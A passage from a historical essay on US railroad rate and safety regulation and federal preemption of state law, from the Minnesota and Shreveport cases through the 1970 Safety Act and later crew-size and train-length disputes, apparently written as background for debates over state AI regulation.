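Freight rates spread in the same way. Minnesota's formula for first-class freight allowed 11.02 cents per hundred pounds for handling at the two ends of the trip, plus 0.98 cents for every 5 miles up to 200 miles and for every 10 miles from there to 400. The rate from St. Paul to Moorhead was about 55 cents. A court-appointed investigator continued the 10-mile step past 400 miles to Spokane, Washington, 1,510 miles from St. Paul, and got $1.79. The ICC had found $2.50 reasonable for that trip. The Northern Pacific would therefore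 have to charge much more per mile outside Minnesota or give up revenue that the ICC thought fair.

The lower court concluded that Minnesota was in effect regulating interstate commerce. On this theory, Minnesota's regulation of local traffic, which made up only 2.67% of the Northern Pacific's freight business, was disturbing rates as far away as Butte, Montana.

Minnesota disputed some of this, saying that the railroads' old rates had been a jumble, so there was no balance to upset, and that it had not designed its formula for trips to Spokane. But it conceded that its rates had altered competition along the border. Railroad commissioners from eight other states warned that almost every local shipment competes with some interstate one. If a state rate was illegal whenever it affected interstate rates, they said, no state could ever lower its rates.

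Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the Court in the *Minnesota Rate Cases* (1913), sided with the states on this point. He reasoned that if Minnesota could never set local rates below the interstate rates that railroads chose, the railroads, rather than the state, would control local rates. That would "maintain the power in name while denying it in fact." Congress could override Minnesota but had not, and Hughes refused to infer a limit on local rates from a federal power that Congress had left unused.

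He left open whether the answer would be different if the ICC found that a state's rates discriminated unjustly against interstate traffic. The ICC had made no such finding about Minnesota's rates.

### Shreveport and the wagons to Marshall

The ICC had already made one. Merchants in Shreveport, Louisiana, competed with merchants in Dallas and Houston to supply the towns of eastern Texas. In 1911 Louisiana's railroad commission complained to the ICC that the railroads charged far more from Shreveport than from the Texas cities. The U.S. Supreme Court gave these examples, with rates in cents per hundred pounds:

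| Freight | From a Texas city | From Shreveport |
|---|---|---|
| Wagons to Marshall | Dallas: 147.7 miles, 36.8 cents | 42 miles, 56 cents |
| Furniture to Longview | Dallas: 124 miles, 24.8 cents | 65.7 miles, 35 cents |
| First-class freight to Lufkin | Houston: 118.2 miles, 50 cents | 112.5 miles, 69 cents |

A Dallas dealer could ship a 1,000-pound wagon to Marshall for $3.68. A Shreveport dealer paid $5.60 to ship one there, though the distance was less than a third as long. Per mile, Shreveport's rate was more than five times as high. Loading and unloading costs explain some of that gap, because a short trip spreads them over fewer miles, but they cannot explain why the shorter trip cost more in total.

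Texas had set many of the low rates, and Commissioner Franklin Lane of the ICC accused the state's railroad commission of a policy of "home protection" for Texas cities. In *Wabash*, Miller had feared that states would use railroad rates against one another but could not point to a case, and the Texas rates were a fairly clear example.

The ICC first set maximum rates from Shreveport for the standard classes of freight. These rates were about the same as Texas's own for similar distances, and the railroads eventually accepted them. The ICC also ordered the railroads not to charge more for carrying anything from Shreveport toward Dallas or Houston than for carrying it the same distance from those cities toward Shreveport. The railroads found this order harder to accept because Texas had set special low rates on particular commodities.

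Suppose Texas required a rate of 15 cents for the first 42 miles out of Dallas, and the ICC considered 25 cents reasonable for the 42 miles from Shreveport to Marshall. The railroads could satisfy the ICC by charging the same rate on both trips, anywhere from 15 to 25 cents. But if Texas's order still bound them, they could only charge 15. Texas would then be setting the price of shipments from Louisiana, below the level the ICC considered reasonable.

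Hughes wrote the opinion again in June 1914, and this time the state lost. He reasoned that Congress could not regulate a state's internal trade for its own sake but could stop an interstate railroad from using local rates to injure interstate trade. The exemption for transport within one state did not help Texas, because Hughes read it as covering local traffic considered on its own, whereas the ICC was dealing with the relation between local and interstate rates. The railroads could therefore raise their Texas rates to the level the ICC had found reasonable, whatever Texas had ordered. The vote was 7–2 (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013), and neither dissenter wrote an opinion.

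The states won in Minnesota and lost in Texas, although both states' rates had drawn trade away from places across the border. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained that the ICC had found unjust discrimination in the Texas case, *Shreveport*, but had made no such finding in the Minnesota cases. States therefore kept their local rates until the ICC investigated and found such discrimination.

The railroads fought the order even though it let them charge more. They said Texas had forced the low rates on them and would retaliate if they defied it. Lane was unsympathetic, saying they had adopted Texas's policy as their own and had never asked a court or the ICC for relief. *The Shreveport Case* sides with the railroads, arguing that the ICC should have proceeded against Texas instead of leaving private companies caught between two governments. That seems fair for the years before the ruling,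 when nobody knew which order would prevail. The note is less convincing when it says the ruling left federal supremacy undecided, because Hughes wrote plainly that a conflicting state order no longer bound the railroads. Texas withdrew the rate soon afterwards.

### From one town's complaint to a whole state's rates

The *Shreveport* remedy was slow because the ICC had to find discrimination against particular places. States also still had a power that the ICC lacked. Counsel in an Arkansas Supreme Court case, *St. L., I. M. & S. Ry. Co. v. State*, pointed out that Arkansas's commission could fix the exact rate a railroad had to charge, while the ICC could not set a minimum. Arkansas had sued for a penalty in that case because a railroad charged 4 cents per hundred pounds, more than the state's rate, on two local shipments of lumber.

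During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson put the railroads under federal control after service broke down at the port of New York. The government returned them to their owners in March 1920. The Transportation Act of that year gave the ICC much more responsibility for keeping the railroads solvent. The ICC could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, and it had to aim for rates that gave efficiently run railroads a fair return on their property. Railroads needed its permission to build or abandon lines. Congress also banned unjust discrimination against interstate commerce as a whole, in addition to particular people and places.

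The Supreme Court based its decision in *Wisconsin Railroad Commission v. Chicago, Burlington & Quincy* (1922) on that last change. The ICC had raised interstate passenger fares to 3.6 cents a mile, but Wisconsin law still capped local fares at 2 cents. The ICC ordered the railroads to charge 3.6 cents throughout the state.

The Supreme Court upheld the order on the ground that low local fares left interstate passengers to pay too much of the cost of the railroad. Suppose a railroad needs an average of 3.6 cents a mile and half its passenger travel is local. If local passengers pay 2 cents, interstate passengers have to pay 5.2 cents. The Court did not accept discrimination against border towns and travellers as a reason for so broad an order, since a cheap ticket between two towns deep inside Wisconsin did not injure a merchant across the state line.

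In the 1880s, Alpheus Stickney had urged states to cut local freight rates so that railroads would raise long-distance ones. After 1922, the ICC could stop any state that tried this. The ruling still let states adjust local rates relative to one another, as long as the general level was high enough to support the railroads' interstate service.

The ICC used this kind of power again in the early 1930s, when it ordered increases in local rates on several commodities to match increases it had allowed on interstate traffic. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded that the state this time was Louisiana, whose commission had brought the Shreveport complaint twenty years earlier.

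State commissions continued to regulate rates, but federal action had often already changed them. A case decided by the California Public Utilities Commission (1924) gives the history of one rate, for carrying lime rock 72 miles within the state. The rate was 50 cents a ton in 1910. Federal orders raised it to 70 cents in 1918 and 90 cents in August 1920, and it was back at 50 cents by 1923. The commission refused to find that 50 cents would have been reasonable during the six months in 1920 when the federal government was guaranteeing railroad earnings. The commission was still ruling on carload rates to Redding, in northern California, 25 years later (California Public Utilities Commission, 1949).

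Some state regulators also took part in federal cases. The Iowa Board of Railroad Commissioners' *Fifty Second Annual Report Railroad Commissioners 1929* (1929) records that one of the board's former members had sat with the ICC in Washington for several weeks as the western representative in a hearing on a rate increase.

### Less federal regulation, and even less room for states

The system set up in 1920 lasted, with adjustments, until the 1970s, when many railroads were failing. The Penn Central, which served much of the Northeast, was losing almost a million dollars a day in 1972, according to *An Elephants' Graveyard* (Langlois 2021). Langlois blames regulation for much of the crisis. He reports that in 1961 the Southern Railroad developed a grain car four times the usual size, which would have cut costs by 60%. The ICC refused to allow it because it would hurt competitors, and the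 railroad won approval only after four years of litigation.

Buck also thinks the ICC was too slow, but he gives more weight to competition from trucks, which ran on public roads while railroads had to pay for their own track. These explanations overlap. Langlois says the ICC kept rates low for bulk goods and high for manufactured ones, so truckers could take the most valuable freight.

Congress loosened federal control a little in 1976 and much more in the Staggers Rail Act of 1980. Railroads could now set most of their own rates and sign contracts with individual customers. The ICC kept control of rates only where a railroad had "market dominance", meaning the shipper had no effective alternative. Langlois reports that about 60% of traffic moved at market rates.

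If federal regulators stopped setting the rate from Dallas to Marshall, Texas might start setting it again. The Staggers Act therefore let a state regulate local rates only if the ICC certified that the state would apply federal standards.

The ICC Termination Act of 1995 removed even that role. It abolished the ICC, gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board, and made the board's authority over rail transport exclusive, even where the track lies entirely in one state. Congress had exempted such intrastate transport from federal regulation in 1887. Under 49 U.S.C. 10501(b), the statute's remedies for the regulation of rail transport are "exclusive and preempt the remedies provided under Federal or State law." A Texas shipper who thinks a local rate is too high can no longer ask Texas to lower it. The shipper can complain to the board if the railroad has market dominance,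 and otherwise has to negotiate or ship by truck.

In *Keep Federal Preemption Of Railroad Regulation On Track*, Lammi (2025) of the Washington Legal Foundation, which favours preemption, argues that preemption is not a tool of deregulation, because its supporters want one federal regulator instead of fifty state ones. His point holds for the 1920 Act, which expanded federal regulation and reduced the states' authority. It fits the 1995 Act less well, because Congress had decided to leave most rates to the market and preempted the states partly so that they could not undo that decision. The stated aim in the House report that he quotes was to "standardize all economic regulation (and deregulation)" of railroads under federal law.

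This still fell short of a moratorium, because the board could hear complaints from shippers with no alternative, and railroads, as common carriers, still had to serve any customer who made a reasonable request.

### Buck's reinterpretation

Buck bases his argument on that surviving duty. He describes the laws from 1887 to 1920 as an attempt to check private power over something everyone needed. Congress wanted railroads to make money, but it also wanted stable service and fair treatment for small shippers and small towns. He argues that from 1976 onwards policymakers cared mainly about railroads' profitability, and he attributes poor service and neglect of smaller places to that choice.

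Buck acknowledges that nearly everyone who has evaluated railroad deregulation considers it a success, but he replies that they have concentrated on the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, two railroads have come to control at least 80% of freight traffic in the East, and another two control at least 80% in the West. The largest railroads earned $344 billion between 2010 and 2023 and returned almost $270 billion to shareholders. Buck wants the board to enforce the common-carrier duty much more strictly, and he is open to renewed regulation or public ownership.

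The figures show that railroads have prospered and that they face little competition from one another. They don't show how much of this came from the 1980 Act and how much came from later mergers that regulators could have refused. Buck's account of the earlier period fits some cases better than others. Equal treatment was good for merchants in Shreveport, but it could raise the price for a farmer in Marshall who bought his wagon from Dallas. It also stopped Texas from using cheap freight to build up its own cities, a practice Maggor would count as industrial policy.

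Statutes and court opinions are not enough to determine who benefited. The railroads went to court to stop the *Shreveport* order, even though it let them raise their Texas rates. The *Wisconsin* ruling let them charge 80% more for a local ticket, but the Court's opinion could not show how many passengers would stay home or buy a car instead. Historians still disagree about whose interests the ICC served in the 1920s, when its legal power over the states was near its height. Some think it had come to identify with the railroads, while Revell (2000) argues in *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy* that its own procedures and precedents gave it considerable independence.

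## Safety law: couplers, boilers, crews and train length

By the 1920s federal regulators could override most of the railroad rates that states set, but the states still had a good deal of power over safety. State AI laws aimed at catastrophic risks also resemble railroad safety rules more than they resemble rate rules. In 1914 Justice Hughes, who wrote the *Minnesota* and *Shreveport* opinions, upheld a Georgia law on locomotive headlights. He called it a "settled principle" that states could protect safety on trains within their borders, including interstate trains, until Congress acted.

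Congress first acted in 1893, with a law on couplers and brakes. Over the next half century, Congress and the Supreme Court displaced many state safety rules. Better federal rules replaced some of them, but nothing replaced the others.

### Why state coupler laws failed

For much of the nineteenth century, an iron link held each freight car to the next. A brakeman stepped between the cars, often while they were moving, and dropped a pin through each end of the link. Many brakemen had their fingers or hands crushed, and people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. Brakemen also climbed on top of moving cars to set the brakes by hand. In 1893, one in nine trainmen was injured at work and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993), a history published by the Federal Railroad Administration.

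These accidents cost the railroads little. Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that courts usually denied a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt by another employee's mistake. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of workplace deaths led to any payment, and the average was about half a year's pay.

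Eli Janney, a clerk in a Virginia dry goods store, had already patented a safer coupler in 1873. He got the idea by hooking his fingers together. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* recounts that the Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept the link and pin on its 13,697 freight cars. Freight cars, unlike most passenger cars, moved from one railroad to another, and an automatic coupler was not much use if the next car had a different kind.

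If one freight car in ten has a Janney coupler and the cars are mixed at random, only one joint in a hundred will have Janney couplers on both cars. At the other 99, a brakeman may have to step between the cars. A railroad that bought couplers for its whole fleet would pay the full cost and get little benefit until other railroads did the same. In 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of railroad managers, recommended the Janney type. A year later, fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had any safety coupler.

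Connecticut, Massachusetts and a few other states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, but according to Invention & Technology, none were effective. Separate state laws could not easily ensure that couplers matched from state to state. Massachusetts' *Safety couplers on freight cars*, still in the state's code, lets a state department choose the coupler after testing. New York State's *Couplers* (2022) requires the Master Car Builders' type. If Massachusetts chose a different type, a brakeman would still have to step between a Massachusetts car and a New York one, even if each state's automatic coupler worked well.

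This patchwork was worse than the one the bondholders complained of in *Peik*, because a railroad can charge different prices in two states but can't change the couplers on every car at the border.

### The Safety Appliance Act

Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher, took up the cause after he saw a brakeman's hand crushed. He joined Iowa's railroad commission in 1883, won a state safety law and then lobbied Congress for a national one. Railroad lobbyists told legislators that the equipment would cost $25 million to $30 million and bankrupt the industry.

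President Benjamin Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) on 2 March 1893. From 1898, cars in interstate traffic needed couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Each train also needed enough power brakes for the engineer to control its speed. A violation carried a $100 fine, and a worker hurt by illegal equipment no longer lost his case just because he had known about it and stayed in the job.

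The sources give a mixed picture of the railroads' attitude. McDonald describes a long fight in Congress and says railroads generally opposed safety laws in the 1880s because of their cost. But he also reports that parts of the industry wanted federal standards because the state ones conflicted. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) similarly says that the American Railway Association came to support a federal law that would supersede state laws. The Act gave that association the first chance to set the standard height of freight-car couplers, and the ICC adopted its proposal.

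The Act's wording left room to argue about whether automatic couplers had to work with each other. PastPaperHero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co*, a case summary, describes how a brakeman in Utah had to join a locomotive with a Janney coupler to a dining car with a Miller hook. Both were automatic, but they did not fit each other, and he lost his hand when he went between the vehicles. A lower court thought the railroad had complied because each vehicle had an automatic coupler. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading in 1904 because it would have defeated the law's purpose.

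### Did the Act make the work safer?

Only 68% of cars had safety couplers by the 1898 deadline, and extensions delayed full enforcement until 1 August 1900. The rates below are McDonald's yearly casualties from coupling and uncoupling cars, divided by the number of trainmen.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
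| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The injury rate fell by more than three-quarters in fifteen years. But the Act can't have caused all of the decline, because much of it came in 1894, years before the deadline. A depression had begun in 1893, and railroads cut nearly 20,000 trainmen. With less traffic there were fewer cars to couple, and the men who kept their jobs were probably more experienced. Some railroads had also been fitting the new equipment since 1888, because it made them more productive as well as safer.

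The fall between 1899 and 1901 is better evidence for the Act. The injury rate dropped by 60% while the workforce was growing, when a business boom would normally have made the work more dangerous. The fall also fits the fact that a joint was safe only if both cars had automatic couplers. With 68% of cars equipped, and the same random mixing as before, only about 46% of joints would have been safe. Equipping the remaining third of cars would more than double that number.

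Aldrich's figures show that coupling deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.78 per thousand American trainmen between 1895 and 1901. A general improvement in railroad safety is an unlikely explanation, because deaths from all causes rose from 6.45 to 7.35 per thousand over the same period. In Britain, where the Act did not apply, coupling deaths fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. The new couplers almost certainly saved many lives and hands. It is less clear how long the railroads would have taken to install them without the Act, though their record before 1893 suggests a long time.

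Later federal equipment rules probably did less. McDonald credits federal locomotive inspection with a fall in boiler accidents from 892 in 1915 to 83 in 1935. Aldrich thinks most of the later rules were modestly useful but dealt with minor dangers. Both could be right, since boiler accidents killed 86 people in 1915, when railroad work killed 2,152 employees. Aldrich gives more credit to laws that made accidents expensive. A federal liability law of 1908 raised the cost of a railroad worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and death rates among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910.

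### A year with no limit on working hours

On 4 March 1907 Congress limited train crews to 16 consecutive hours of work, but the limit did not take effect for a year. Washington State passed a very similar law, which took effect in June 1907. In early July, the Northern Pacific kept a crew on an interstate train for more than 16 hours. The state sued and won a $1,000 penalty.

Washington's supreme court upheld the penalty, reasoning that the federal law could not displace anything until it took effect, because a law cannot be operative and inoperative at the same time. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Northern Pacific v. Washington* (1912). Chief Justice Edward White held that the state lost its power as soon as Congress passed the federal law. He cited a House committee report, according to which railroads needed the year before the law took effect to move employees and crew-change points.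 If states could enforce the same limit during that year, the railroads would lose the time to adjust.

As a result, no government could limit the hours of a crew on an interstate train between March 1907 and March 1908. White's argument works reasonably well for Washington, whose law was new. But the ruling also suspended the laws of states that already limited hours, where the argument is weak because railroads would have adjusted to those limits and needed no extra time.

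The federal law also displaced stricter state limits. It let telegraph operators at railroad offices that never closed work nine hours a day, while New York's law allowed eight. In 1914 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a judgment against a railroad under New York's law.

The U.S. Supreme Court later became more reluctant to leave such a gap. In *Welch v. New Hampshire* (1939), it let the state enforce its limit on truck drivers' hours until the ICC's limit took effect. The Court said that, given the number of people dying on the roads, it could not infer that Congress meant to remove a state safety rule before a suitable federal one was ready.

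### Firebox doors and cab curtains

Federal law could also displace a state rule when no federal rule on the subject was coming. Georgia, for example, required locomotives to have firebox doors that the fireman could open with his foot. The glare from an ordinary door nearly blinded him for a while, so he couldn't help the engineer watch the track. Wisconsin required curtains to keep snow and wind out of the cab from mid-November to the end of March, because snow had been soaking the crews' clothes.

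The ICC had no rule on either subject, but in *Napier v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Company* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both state requirements. Justice Louis Brandeis assumed that they did not conflict with any federal rule and interfered with commerce only incidentally. But Congress had given the ICC general power over the design, construction and material of every part of a locomotive, and he concluded that this power occupied the whole field.

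Georgia could regulate headlights but not firebox doors because federal law changed. The 1911 federal law still covered only boilers when Hughes upheld the headlight rule in 1914. Congress extended the law to the entire locomotive in 1915.

In the *Minnesota Rate Cases*, Hughes had refused to let a federal power limit the states when Congress had not used it. Brandeis could say that Congress had used its power here, by giving the ICC authority over locomotives. Even so, a fireman working through a Wisconsin winter would have no right to a curtain unless the ICC acted. Brandeis told anyone who wanted more protection to apply to the ICC, and pointed out that it could set different rules for different regions and seasons.

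In 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Safety Appliance Act had superseded state laws on the same subject, including their penalties, so even a state rule identical to the federal one could be preempted. A state inspector who found a car without the handholds that federal law required could not seek a state fine for it.

### Arizona's short trains

From 1912, Arizona limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. No federal law or order displaced the limits before the Second World War. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limits under the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine it had applied against Illinois in *Wabash*.

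The limit was meant to reduce injuries from slack, the loose play between railroad cars. Trains need slack to start moving and go round curves, and the gap between two cars can change by as much as six or seven inches. At six inches per coupling, a 100-car train has about 50 feet of slack. When the front of the train stops or starts sharply, the movement runs back along the train and can throw people around in the caboose, the crew car at the end.

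Arizona sued the Southern Pacific in 1940 for running trains longer than state law allowed. The trial lasted five and a half months, and the judge accepted the railroad's main claims. In 1938 the company had run about 18,600 freight trains, 4,304 more than it would have needed without the limit. The limit cost the two railroads that crossed Arizona a combined total of about $1 million a year. They had to break up long trains at the California border and in New Mexico, and the Arizona limit often governed trains as far away as El Paso, Texas.

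The trial judge also found that the limit made railroads more dangerous. Slack caused 399 casualties among American railroad workers in 1939, three of them fatal. Trains killed 1,398 people at road crossings in the same year, and running more trains gives them more chances to hit someone. The judge compared casualties among employees on freight trains in Arizona and New Mexico from 1930 to 1940:

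| | Arizona | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 251 | 129 |
| Per million train-miles | 10.03 | 7.97 |
| Per hundred million car-miles | 18.10 | 12.84 |

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Arizona's casualty rate was 26% higher per train-mile, but it should have been about the same as New Mexico's if Arizona's only problem was having more trains. More trains mean more meetings between trains, which might explain part of the difference. Hills, yards and busier lines might explain it too. The figures also imply that the average train had about 55 cars in Arizona and 62 in New Mexico, so the comparison is not between short trains and very long ones.

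Chief Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the majority, concluded that the limit's safety benefit was at most slight and doubtful, and that the national interest in efficient railroads outweighed it. He also worried that every state might set its own limit. State legislators had introduced 164 bills on train length since 1920. If all of them had passed, a train from Nebraska to California might have met six different limits. But only three became law, and courts had already struck down two of those. The only freight limits still in force, in Arizona and Oklahoma, were both 70 cars.

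Justice Hugo Black dissented, accusing the Court of acting as a "super-legislature" by asking whether Arizona had been right about the danger of long trains. He said there was plenty of evidence on each side and elected legislators should decide what to do. He also argued that the supposed burden on commerce was only a matter of money, since the railroads could have moved the same goods just as quickly in shorter trains if they had been willing to pay for it.

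Stone gave judges a larger role because about 93% of the freight traffic in Arizona was interstate, so people who could not vote there bore much of the cost. Black answered that Congress could protect those people. Congress knew about Arizona's law, and in 1937 the Senate had passed a national 70-car limit, although the bill died in a House committee. The railroads had never asked Congress to override Arizona.

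### Why full-crew laws survived

The Court was much more willing to uphold laws on crew size. A 1907 Arkansas law required a crew of six on many freight trains: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. The Court upheld it in 1911 and upheld full-crew laws again in 1916 and 1931.

In 1945, Stone explained why a state could make a railroad hire more people but could not make it run shorter trains. He said full-crew laws had little effect beyond the state. A train could pick up an extra brakeman at the Arkansas border and drop him off on the other side, whereas a 100-car train had to be taken apart before it entered Arizona. This difference is real, but it doesn't depend on which law prevented more injuries.

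Railroads challenged the Arkansas laws again in the 1960s, arguing that diesel locomotives and other improvements had made the extra men unnecessary. A federal trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific* (1968). Black, who had dissented in 1945, wrote the opinion. He said again that the evidence on safety was mixed and that legislators should weigh the cost of the extra workers against the danger of accidents.

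### The Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970

Until 1970 federal regulators had separate powers over such matters as brakes, signals and locomotives, but no general authority over railroad safety. Federal inspectors who found other dangers could point them out to a railroad but could not make it fix them. The Federal Railroad Safety Act gave authority over every area of railroad safety to the Secretary of Transportation, who delegated it to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). McDonald traces the Act to discussions among railroads, unions, states and the Department of Transportation. The Act strongly emphasized national uniformity but let states help enforce the federal standards.

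After *Napier*, such a broad grant of power might have wiped out every state safety rule at once. Congress avoided this with an express preemption clause, now section 20106 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. A state may keep or adopt a railroad safety rule until the Secretary issues a regulation or order "covering the subject matter" of that rule. After that, the state may have a stricter rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

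- The state needs it to eliminate or reduce an essentially local safety hazard.
- It is not incompatible with federal law.
- It does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

If the FRA had no rule on how often railroads must inspect bridges, Colorado could require an inspection every six months. If the FRA then required one inspection a year, federal law would preempt Colorado's general rule. Colorado might still be able to require extra inspections of a particular bridge below an unstable cliff, if it met the other conditions. It could not require them merely because it thought annual inspections were too infrequent, since that objection would apply equally in other states.

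States therefore usually cannot set stricter requirements than a federal rule does, with a narrow exception for local dangers. But state law remains in force where the agency has not used its power to regulate, which is the reverse of *Napier*. The Act also avoids the gap in *Northern Pacific*, at least if a court finds that a federal rule does not cover a subject until the rule takes effect.

The Supreme Court explained the word "covering" in *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993). A train had hit Thomas Easterwood's truck at a crossing in Cartersville, Georgia, and killed him. His widow sued under state law, arguing that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked proper warning devices.

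She lost her claim about the train's speed. Federal rules allowed freight trains to travel at up to 60 miles an hour on that class of track, and she accepted that the train was going slower. She argued that it should have slowed further at such a dangerous crossing. The Court held that the federal speed limits already covered the subject, even though they depended on the quality of the track, so a jury could not in effect set a lower limit for that crossing.

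The claim about warning devices survived because the federal rules set requirements for devices that railroads installed with federal money, and nothing showed that this crossing had received federal money. The Court said that to preempt a state law, a federal rule must "substantially subsume" its subject, not just touch on it or relate to it. This test protects many state rules, but it requires comparing closely what each rule does.

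### Injury suits after Minot

Preemption could leave injured people with no claim even if the railroad had broken a federal rule. In January 2002, a Canadian Pacific train derailed near Minot, North Dakota, and released a cloud of ammonia. One man died and hundreds of people were hurt. Federal courts dismissed suits over the accident because federal rules covered track inspection, although some plaintiffs said the railroad had broken those rules.

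Congress amended the preemption clause in 2007. Under the amended clause, federal law does not preempt a state-law suit for injury, death or property damage if the plaintiff alleges that a railroad violated a federal safety standard, a valid state safety law, or its own plan or rule created under a federal regulation. Congress applied the change to pending suits over events on or after 18 January 2002, the date of the Minot derailment.

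Easterwood's speed claim would still fail after this amendment, because the train had complied with the federal speed limit. If it had been going 70 miles per hour, above the limit, his widow could have sued under state law. Federal law sets the speed limit, and state courts can award damages when a railroad exceeds it.

The amendment did not change the older locomotive law. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the family of a railroad machinist who had developed cancer sued the makers of locomotive parts that contained asbestos. The Supreme Court threw out the claims that the parts were badly designed and that the makers should have warned him, relying on *Napier*, its 1926 decision about firebox doors and curtains.

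### Crew size, long trains and California's locomotives

In 2019 the FRA dropped a proposal to require at least two people on most trains and announced that this decision also prevented states from requiring them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the FRA's action in 2021, partly because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment.

The FRA changed course in April 2024 and adopted a rule that generally required two-person crews. It intended the rule to replace the differing state laws. Several railroads challenged the rule in court, but a victory could leave them facing several state crew rules instead of one federal rule, because the 1970 Act lets states regulate crew size again if no valid federal action covers it.

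Train length is harder for states to regulate. Legislators in several states have proposed limits of about 8,500 feet, or 1.6 miles. A state that passed such a limit in 2026 could argue under the 1970 Act that no federal rule covered the subject. The railroads could still challenge the limit under *Southern Pacific* and the 1995 law that gave the Surface Transportation Board exclusive authority over rail transport.

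Courts can apply these federal statutes broadly, as an Ohio case shows. In 2022, Ohio's supreme court held that federal law preempted a state law that generally barred trains from blocking a road crossing for more than five minutes. Blocked crossings can delay ambulances as well as commuters. But to comply with the law, a very long train might have to run faster, stop elsewhere or split up, so a rule about a road crossing can also control how a railroad runs its trains. In 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

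California's rule on locomotive pollution raised a different problem, because the state needed federal permission to enforce important parts of it. The state's Air Resources Board adopted the rule in 2023. It limited idling, made railroads set aside money for cleaner equipment and, from 2030, would have barred many locomotives more than 23 years old. Railroads sued, arguing that federal law preempted the rule. California asked the Environmental Protection Agency for authorisation under the Clean Air Act, but withdrew its request in January 2025, shortly before President Trump returned to office.

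## Statistical studies: who wanted railroad regulation and who gained

Railroads fought the state rate laws of the 1870s, but by the 1890s parts of the industry wanted national safety standards, so it is not obvious what they wanted in 1887, when Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act. Economists and political scientists have studied votes for clues about who wanted regulation, and share prices for clues about who investors expected to gain from it.

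To study a vote, a researcher collects facts about each legislator or county, such as how much grain local farms grew, and fits an equation that predicts the vote from them. The usual equation is a logit:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

Here p is the probability of a yes vote, the x's are the facts, and the b's are weights that the researcher estimates. Suppose a is 0 and the only fact is grain output per farm, with a weight of 0.5 for every thousand bushels. The predicted probability of a yes vote is then 50% in a county that grows no grain and 73% in one that grows 2,000 bushels per farm.

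These equations can look better than they are because they predict most votes correctly. If 83 out of 100 legislators voted yes, guessing that all of them did would be right 83 times, so an equation that predicts 84 votes correctly explains very little.

### What Illinois voters expected in 1870

Illinois voters approved a new state constitution in 1870 and voted separately on its railroad article. The article ordered the legislature to set reasonable maximum rates and to stop unjust discrimination. Kanazawa and Noll studied the results in 101 counties to work out what people expected regulation to do. They left out Cook County, which includes Chicago.

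Whether people stood to gain from regulation depended partly on how many railroads served their county. People in a county with no railroad had good reason to worry that rates would be set too low for anyone to build one, since even a monopoly railroad was better than wagons on bad roads. People in a county with one railroad had the most to gain from lower rates. But if regulation was going to help railroads fix prices, people in every county should have opposed it.

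| What voters expected | No railroad | One railroad | Several competing railroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A railroad cartel | Against | Against | Strongly against |
| Fair rates | For | Strongly for | Mildly against |
| Rates too low to repay investors | Against | Strongly for | For |

The article won at least two-thirds of the vote in every county, so hardly anyone seems to have expected a cartel. Support was also strongest among people with a lot to ship. In an otherwise average county, the equation predicts 77% support at the lowest grain output per farm and 92% at the highest. For coal output, the range is 83% to 96%. Support was about 76% with a port on the Mississippi, where farmers could ship by river instead, and 84% without one.

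Predicted support was 78% in counties with no track and 90% in those with the most, which suggests that some people worried about construction. Support also rose with the number of railroads, which is puzzling because competition should already have kept rates down where there were several. Kanazawa and Noll suggest that farmers in those counties were voting to help farmers elsewhere, or hoped to push rates below cost. Either explanation is possible, but county totals can't show why individuals voted as they did.

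The delegates who wrote the constitution were less enthusiastic than the voters. About three-quarters of them voted to keep the requirement for maximum rates. In areas with no track, the predicted chance that a delegate would vote to keep it was only 9% for a Democrat and 21% for a Republican. In areas with the most track, it was over 95% for either party. Kanazawa and Noll conclude that railroads had more influence over delegates than over voters, especially through the argument that regulation would stop construction. That seems plausible, but their equations correctly predicted only 77% to 80% of the delegates' votes, which is not much better than guessing that everyone voted to keep the requirement.

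Railroads kept building track in the Granger states under the rate laws, according to figures that Charles Detrick published in 1903 and Kanazawa and Noll reuse. In 1874 and 1875, when all four states had such laws, their track grew by 6%, compared with 4.1% in four similar neighbouring states and 5.5% in the whole country. In Minnesota, though, track grew by only 2.1% while the state's 1874 law was in force, after growing by 79% between 1871 and 1873.

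Two years is a short test, because railroads may have been finishing lines they had already planned. Illinois's railroad commission reported in 1871 that towns were hurrying to get lines built before their approved subsidies expired. The figures are good evidence that the Granger laws did not halt construction, but they can't rule out a smaller or slower effect.

### Local interests and general politics in Congress

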